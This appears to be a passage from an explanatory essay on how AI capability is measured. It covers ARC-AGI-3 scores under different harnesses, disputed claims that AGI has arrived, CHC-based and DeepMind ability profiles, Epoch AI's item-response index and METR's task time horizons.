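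| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

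With the standard harness, Astra usually did better with more reasoning effort, although it did better with reasoning off than at low effort. With the adapter, effort made little difference. The widely quoted 99.9% is the best of six results ranging from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the differences may be due to chance.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands a game, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. It had wrongly expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had in effect reached human parity on the benchmark.

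Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It described each game in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, which control moved which part, and what had to happen in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

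The score does not include cost, just as Legg and Hutter's measure did not include computing power. The run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, most of it to compensate them for their time and for agreeing to come.

### The model or its memory

One model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, so it's unclear whether the test measured the model or how the harness managed its memory. OpenAI's July experiment helps separate the two. In the table below, each row is one model and each column is one way of managing memory.

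| Model | Reasoning discarded between moves | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Both matter a great deal. Better memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score, but it still scored far below Astra, even though Sol was playing the easier public games. The adapter also didn't cause the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, since neither run used it.

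Preserved reasoning accounts for only part of the adapter's benefit. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. Most of that gain presumably came from the adapter's better handling of a long history, though ARC Prize did not test the two settings separately.

The case for counting the higher score is that the harness didn't retain the model's reasoning between moves, while the human testers could remember their earlier thoughts. Nobody would set a baseline for how fast people learn games by testing someone who forgot everything between moves except her own notes. OpenAI adds that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without them measures a product that few customers use.

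The standard harness is meant to make models comparable. It gives every model the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game, and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to cope with those conditions. It has also seen how much a harness can affect scores. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness from researchers at Duke University and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0.0% both ways. The researchers had designed their harness around three public games, so scores obtained with it partly reflect their ingenuity.

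Other experiments support this worry. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes experiments in which models wrote the rules of each game as a program, tested the program against what had happened, and used it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 13.3%, reached 95.35%. Two Claude models together reached about 99%. However, these were public games, and the researchers reran any game with a score below 80 on a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

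Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, added a sentence to a coding agent's instructions encouraging it to stop and report when it got into difficulty. A simple script then reminded it of the goal and told it to carry on. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The agent received no new information about the games, but it did use more computing. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an openly available model to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This score isn't comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the harness and the games are different.

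ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled, because the standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. This is sensible, but it only works if people include the labels when they quote the scores.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports of the launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. TNW also found that a draft of OpenAI's announcement, sent to journalists in advance, gave Astra's score as 98.6%, the adapter result at maximum effort. The published version used 99.9%, which came from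 a lower effort setting.

By the end of the year, which model came first depended on the harness. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Within about six months, the leading models' scores with adapters were so high that ARC-AGI-3 no longer separated them, which is known as saturation. Their scores still differ with the standard harness, and the test remains hard for smaller models. Five of those listed in ARC Prize's *Results* for October and early November scored between 0.17% and 5.81%.

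### Claims that general intelligence had arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something like human-level ability in all areas, but definitions differ. Within days of Astra's release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

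ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It reported that Astra met the efficiency part of this definition on ARC-AGI-3, but declined to call it AGI, and had said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Astra's efficient learning of 55 small games is good evidence about how it learns small games, but the definition covers many other skills.

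One could object that the series can never show that AGI has arrived, because every success leads to a harder test. ARC Prize accepts part of this objection. It built the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and calls that gap a moving target by definition. The next version, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas. Under this approach, the series would end only when nobody could think of a task that ordinary people still learn more efficiently than machines. That standard is demanding, but Huang and Brockman did not offer any standard.

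Other results also suggest that Astra's general ability did not improve as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score. TNW reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining many benchmarks. OpenAI's own figures are uneven, ranging from 97.6% on a test of very hard mathematics to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's record with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that many of the proposed ones had not been tried on Astra. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in typed conversation. The list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to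 make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which checks whether machines can do people's paid jobs. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. The other entries include Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test and Levels of AGI, a framework that rates breadth and performance separately.

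The society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof. Astra put it into a form that a computer can check, and verified it.

Some of the disagreement is only about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could by then do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts this with the views of two researchers who used the term long before the AI companies did. Ben Goertzel has tried Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent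 system would not have to read the entire internet first.

Bach's objection draws on Chollet's definition, which relates skill to both prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting a player's actions in a new game. It controls for prior knowledge only indirectly, by using games that should require no more of it than a small child has. But Astra had already been trained on far more text than any human tester could read in a lifetime, and perhaps on many similar games. If that training helped, Astra's score overstates how efficiently it learned the new games.

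## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns small games, but people also read, calculate, listen, remember past events and guess what others are thinking. A broader approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test an AI system on each. Psychologists already have such a list in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individual patients follow it, at least implicitly.

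### How psychologists arrived at the list

The list comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain why results on many tests are correlated. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of synonyms, general knowledge, number series and shape puzzles. Results on the synonyms and general knowledge tests correlate at 0.7, as do results on the number series and shape puzzles. Every other pair correlates at only 0.4. The strong correlations suggest two abilities, which a psychologist might call acquired knowledge and reasoning. The weaker ones suggest that people who have more of one ability tend to have more of the other.

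Psychologists have been analysing test results in this way for over a century. Carroll surveyed their studies in 1993 and arranged the factors in three layers. Kevin McGrew later combined Carroll's model with that of Cattell and Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the combined model. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities. The middle layer has 16 broad ones, including reasoning about new problems, visual processing and smell. The top layer is a single factor called g, for general intelligence.

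AI researchers made little use of this work for a long time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that they argued about general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence tests. Exceptions include *AI Evaluation* (2014), which pointed out that the usual topics of an AI textbook roughly correspond to some of the CHC abilities.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

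*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, 2025) turns the theory into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Ten broad abilities are worth 10 points each, for a total of 100, and each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. The score leaves out smell, touch and bodily movement because it is meant to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs.

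Each narrower ability has its own tasks, many of them adapted from tests for people. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the examinee has to say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. In another, which neuropsychologists use with patients, the examinee sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test, but two graders may arrive at different scores.

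| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Discovering rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Mainly sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mainly made-up facts |
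| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mainly visual reasoning and perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether in this assessment. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

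GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage means that it could not reliably recall an address a user had mentioned the day before, or describe the plot of a film she had shown it the previous weekend. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that models are frozen after training, so nothing that happens in a conversation changes them. Users get round this by giving the model a long record to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness, and say that it fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They object similarly to using web search to make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

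Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps and thought only long-term memory needed a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The scores cover only GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no other models in August 2026, so the 57% is no guide to the best current systems. Models have improved enormously at ARC-type puzzles, for example, which count towards the reasoning score. Anyone making a new assessment would also have to decide how much credit for memory to give a system that keeps notes.

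### From a grid to a percentile for each ability

Google DeepMind had proposed a coarser scheme in 2023. Its *Levels of AGI* is a grid that separates breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) from performance (how well it does them). In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd classes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as narrow but strong and suggests that the early language model GPT-2 was general but weak. A general system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th. Even in the 2025 update, the best systems were only "emerging", one level below competent.

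The grid distinguishes a brilliant chess computer from a general intelligence, but it does not specify which tasks count. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list ten faculties to address this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. One of the colleagues, Shane Legg, co-wrote the formula for universal intelligence. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it too.

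One proposal is to test each mental ability with many tasks in different formats. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on the answers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each ability is the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system might score at the 95th percentile for reasoning, for instance, and the 20th for learning.

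Percentiles are easy to understand, but they show only how a system ranks against people. The same small improvement can move a system past many people near the middle of the range, where most people score, but past hardly anyone near the top. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile cannot rise, however much it improves.

Burnell and colleagues also treat workarounds differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. They judge what a system accomplishes, not how, so a notes file that works as well as a human memory would count as memory. They accept that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, and compare this to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. Their partial remedy is to give the human sample the same tools.

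### A competition for missing tests

The profiles in the paper by Burnell and colleagues describe imaginary systems, because the field lacked good tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to develop tests for these five abilities, with $200,000 in prizes. The competition accepted entries for a month in the spring of 2026.

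zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. In half of its eight games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes midway. In one run, the model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. The other games are simplified battles in which the player has to discover which creatures beat which. One model found an ideal match-up on its third turn, spent about ten turns rechecking worse ones, and committed to it just as the rules reversed.

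Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial, but the framework requires a much larger, representative sample. zxsimon says a good test should either closely resemble the work a model will do or give stable results when the wording changes, and acknowledges that Turn Bench does neither.

GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the four $25,000 grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The piece also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI had written another winning entry. It gives no other evidence for this, and a test written by an AI could still be good.

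### Whether human factors fit machines

Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. If everyone remembered yesterday equally well, memory for yesterday would never appear as a factor, however much people relied on it. AI systems differ in other ways, such as size, training data and whether they accept images. Kearns found that the main factor in one set of results seemed to be a proxy for model size, which suggests that the pattern of factors found in people does not simply carry over to AI.

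The same test can also measure different things in people and machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the patterns as text instead of images. A low score on the image version may therefore reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning.

AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports a study of personality questionnaires in which response biases, meaning habits of answering in one direction whatever the content, accounted for 81–90% of the apparent personality of leading models, compared with 9–16% in people. Ability tests should suffer less from this bias because they have right answers, but the study shows that a test validated on people may not work on machines.

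Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list of mental abilities has to be based on them. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They concede that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will have others that people lack. Current models, for example, already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

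I think a distinction between two uses of the list answers much of the objection.

The list works well as a checklist, because finding out whether a machine can do what people can do requires testing it on human abilities, regardless of what makes machines differ from each other. It works less well for inferring one ability from another. A psychologist who sees a high vocabulary score can expect the same person to read well, because the two abilities go together in people. But a tester cannot assume that a model that excels at mathematics will remember a name.

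*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the CHC theory of human abilities had an independent origin, but that test designers must separately choose how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight the results and what counts as a pass, and should disclose those choices.

### What an average hides

Averaging abilities with equal weights lets strengths compensate for a missing ability. A system that scores 100% on six abilities, 80% on three and 0% on long-term memory storage has a mean of 84% and a minimum of 0%. If its developers raise memory to 40% but reasoning falls from 100% to 50% as a result, the mean drops to 83% and the minimum rises to 40%. The second version may well be better for an assistant that has to follow a project for months, despite its lower mean.

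The minimum also has faults. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero, so it would show no progress between them, and a single badly designed test could determine the result. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and acknowledge that the total "could be misleading". They use equal weights to prioritise breadth, call this one of many reasonable options, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Their abstract still gives the two totals, which are easier to quote than twenty scores.

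The way the designers divide up the abilities also affects the score, though less in this case. McGrew lists 16 abilities and counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging those two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

A profile can also hide unevenness within an ability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of 544 simple questions in groups of four variations. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.6% when they had to get all four variations right across repeated attempts. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the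 wrong answers.

Small error rates matter for long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it will fail a 23-step task slightly more than half the time.

### Which people set the standard

The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not someone who merely has a degree. Their sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem, and many graduates could not answer all three. *Levels of AGI* also sets a demanding standard by comparing systems with skilled people. Todd defends that choice by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random.

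Burnell and colleagues instead want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. A system could therefore beat most of that sample in general knowledge and still lose points under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. Because the sample leaves out adults with less schooling, it does not represent humanity as a whole. Burnell and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that real-world tasks draw on knowledge and abilities people typically develop through formal education.

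Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would do so, since the chance would be one half to the tenth power. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the figure. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, it would be about one person in eleven. A system that falls short of this standard may still have a more even profile than most people in the sample.

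### Rating the tasks instead

Another option is to describe what each task demands. Zhou and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Its 18 scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, branches of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model rates every question on every scale. For example, a question about drug doses might need a lot of medical knowledge, a little arithmetic and no social understanding.

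Comparing these ratings with a model's right and wrong answers shows how demanding a question can be on each scale before the model usually fails. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and their predictions were better than those of methods that learn directly from the text of the questions. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that had not been used to fit the predictions.

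ADeLe doesn't need a human sample or a set of weights to produce a profile, and researchers can check whether its scales are useful by testing its predictions. But people still chose the 18 scales, and the profiles depend on a language model's ratings of the questions. If that model misjudges what makes a question hard for other models, their profiles will also be wrong.

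## Placing models and tasks on one statistical scale

Where ADeLe relies on a language model's ratings, item response theory (IRT) infers difficulty from results. If only strong examinees answer a question correctly, it must be hard. Because identifying strong examinees also depends on knowing which questions are hard, IRT estimates ability and difficulty together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed IRT to tell the two apart. A mark of 60% could come from a good student taking a hard exam or a mediocre one taking an easy exam.

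### Capability, difficulty and slope

The research group Epoch AI applies IRT to AI in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula is a logistic function, which has an S-shaped graph. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and zero as it falls below, and the slope determines how quickly.

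Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, the coloured grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. For WeirdML, 4.6 times 0.08 is about 0.37, which the formula converts to an expected score of 59%. For ARC-AGI, 4.6 times 0.21 is about 0.97, which gives 72%. In the table below, the first two rows are Epoch AI's and the last two follow from the formula.

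| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A steep benchmark separates models well when their capability is close to its difficulty, but it soon saturates. The expected ARC-AGI score rises by 24 percentage points between capabilities of 145 and 150, but by only half a point between 169 and 174, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

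Epoch AI estimates how capable each model is from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Many sets of values fit almost equally well, so the index gives each model's average capability over the plausible sets, along with a 90% interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, presumably because a score near 0% or 100% gives little idea of how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

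### Comparing models that never took the same test

The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, but a model doesn't have to be run on all of them. The index can still compare an old model with a new one, as an invented example shows. Both tests in the example have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 100 |
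| Middle | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 140 |

Old scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, and we can set both at 100. Middle scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points higher, at 120. Middle scores 27% on the hard test, so that test is 10 points above Middle, at 130. New scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points above the test, at 140. New is therefore 40 points ahead of Old, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that if they swapped tests, Old would score about 5% on the hard one and New about 98% on the easy one.

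The comparison is only reliable if the scores that link the tests are. Suppose Middle's developers had trained it on questions much like those in the hard test, and it scored 50% instead of 27%. The hard test would then appear to have a difficulty of 120, and New's estimated capability would drop to 130, even though its own scores had not changed. One misleading score distorts the estimates less when there are dozens of benchmarks and many models, but the errors will not cancel out if developers generally train for the newest tests.

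### An arbitrary zero and unit

Starting the example at 100 was arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change any expected score. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore can't determine the zero or the size of a point. Epoch AI sets both by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The Celsius scale similarly used the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI also notes that the scale has no maximum.

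It's harder to tell whether equal gaps on the index represent equal differences in capability, the way equal gaps in degrees Celsius represent equal differences in temperature. On any one benchmark, they do in a limited sense. A gain of 10 points always multiplies the ratio of marks won to marks lost by the same factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML. But this follows from the choice of a logistic curve, and a different curve might fit the same scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ for this reason and argues that neither has true intervals. A straight line on a graph of the index is useful for forecasting the index, but it doesn't establish that AI capability itself is improving at a constant rate.

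### The index in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of five points would take about four months, but Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

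Small differences on the index call for some caution, because a model's score can change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 166 and GPT-6 Astra a higher score. Epoch AI periodically updates its data and refits the index, which probably explains the changes. Changes of two or three points are about half the size of the gap between 169 and 174.

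### Averages of chosen benchmarks

Artificial Analysis takes a more familiar approach in its Intelligence Index, choosing the benchmarks itself and revising the set when benchmarks become too easy for models.

Revisions to the index can make its scores confusing. In September 2026, many comparisons put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 66 to 61. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) traced those figures to an outdated version of the index and found the models tied at 53 on the current one. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* also reports the tie. Fable 5.1's score had dropped 13 points, erasing its lead, although the model hadn't changed. A reader who compared the old 66 with a newer model's score on the current version might conclude that AI had got worse.

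Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to its index while keeping the old ones, which link older models to newer models. But a plain average is easier to explain and to check by hand, and its designers can remove a flawed test without changing the rest. Both methods depend on the choice of benchmarks. If Epoch AI added 20 chess tests, models that play chess well would rise in its index, as they would in a plain average.

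Designers can also choose tests for a stated purpose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but was weak at software engineering, so a software company would have reason to ignore the overall ranking.

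### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar curve but measures a task's difficulty by the hours skilled people take to complete it, instead of in points. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. Bloom and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter ones. METR then has a model attempt the tasks, records which attempts succeed, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

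chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × doublings))

"Doublings" is the number of times you would have to double the task's length to reach the horizon, and it is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. Suppose a model's fitted horizon is 4 hours and its fitted slope is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings short of the horizon. Two times 0.6 is 1.2, and the formula gives a 77% chance of success.

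| Time a skilled person needs | Doublings needed to reach the horizon | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon of only 48 minutes at 80% success instead of 50%. The usual figure is therefore far too high for someone who needs reliable work.

In IRT terms, the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task is the task's difficulty, and the logarithm of a model's time horizon is its capability. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from how models perform, while METR bases it on how long people take, before any model attempts the task. An hour is easier to understand than a point on an index, but METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

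*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

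### Horizons of up to 27 hours

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little more than a threefold increase each year.

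A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long a skilled person would need for a task, not how long the model works without help. The model may take far less time, just as a pocket calculator instantly finishes a multiplication that takes a person ten minutes on paper. An agent can also run for three days without completing a job that a programmer would finish in a morning. How long a system keeps running also depends on how long people allow it to, which is a question of autonomy. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, discusses what such a figure means, using Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

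METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the 27-hour result comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, so it also doesn't show that models can do half of all jobs that take 27 hours. A lawyer's 27-hour task might be harder or easier for a model, and we can't tell which from METR's curve.

### Why measurement is getting harder

Long tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has often had to estimate human times instead. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the November tasks are also mostly estimates.

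A test can't locate a model's limit precisely if the model fails few of its tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's set of tasks was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but the estimate was still informative because even the bottom of the interval was slightly above the previous leader's score of about five hours.

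The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. METR's original analysis averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Accounting for people who had tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a typical person would need longer than those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

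ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easier ones, and horizons have been growing even faster than METR estimates.

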